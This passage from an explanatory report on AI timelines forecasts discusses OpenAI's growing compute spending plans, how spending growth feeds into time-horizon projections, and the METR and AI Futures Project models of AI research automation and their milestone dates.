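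OpenAI's spending plans have grown since the forecast. In September 2025 the company expected to spend about $350 billion on rented servers by 2030, plus $100 billion for reserve capacity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans $100 billion in extra spending on reserve servers*. Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reports that the company gave investors a target of about $600 billion in February 2026, and that a July presentation put computing and infrastructure at about $856 billion. Part of the increase could be a change of definition, since the categories may differ. Actual spending also rose sharply in the second half of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

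A larger spending total affects the forecast only through the growth rate. If OpenAI spends $50 billion on computing in 2026, its spending would have to grow 17% a year to total $350 billion over five years, and 64% a year to total $856 billion. With the 36% yearly gain in performance per dollar, computing power would grow 1.6-fold a year under the smaller plan and 2.2-fold under the larger one. Under the proportional model, the horizon would then grow about 70% faster with the larger plan.

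OpenAI may not carry out the plan. *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that the investment firm Bernstein added up the company's disclosed contracts and reached $614 billion by 2030. The total assumes every contract runs on schedule, and Bernstein notes that delays, cancellations or changes in hardware purchases could reduce or postpone the spending. Yearly spending under these contracts peaks at $184 billion in 2031. If spending then stayed flat, cheaper chips alone would give a doubling time of about 27 months with a multiplier of 1 and about 11 months with a multiplier of 2.5.

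The larger plans mostly postpone the slowdown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes exponential growth in compute, algorithms and data as technically feasible until around 2030, and reports that experts disagree about what happens after that.

### Newer forecasts with slower compute growth

Thomas Kwa's forecast in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) includes both a slowdown and AI's help with research. Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and its growth then declines from twofold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. The number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Software improves according to

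dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

where S is the efficiency of the software, L human labour, C computing power and f the share of research tasks that AI has automated. Humans concentrate on the tasks that remain, so going from 50% to 99% automation puts 50 times as much labour on each of them. Kwa gives labour a small weight, with α around 0.21 in the middle of his ranges, so this raises research output only about 2.3-fold. Even so, the median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032.

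That is early enough for most of the slowdown to come too late to matter. Kwa writes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or someone deliberately slows it. He defines a wall as growth in compute and labour slowing around 2030, no new architecture appearing, and developers finding nothing new worth spending on. The forecast is tentative. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours, describes the parameters as educated guesses, and doubts that anyone can test it on earlier data, because AI did little of the research before 2025. He also uses a single path for computing power, so the results do not show how much an earlier slowdown would delay progress.

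The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a larger model of the same family. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the approach to older forecasts that, like Whitfill and colleagues, multiply training compute by software efficiency. The group's main milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next update, in August, moved its forecasts slightly earlier again.

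These dates fall before the expected slowdown, so the slowdown mainly affects the later part of the forecast range. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it projects computing power and human labour to grow more slowly further into the future. If the milestone is not reached in the next few years, the remaining possible dates are spread over many later years.

The model's forecast depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon takes more or less effective compute than the one before. Kwa found that changing this setting alone could move the milestone from 2028 to 2049, and he thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to determine the right setting.
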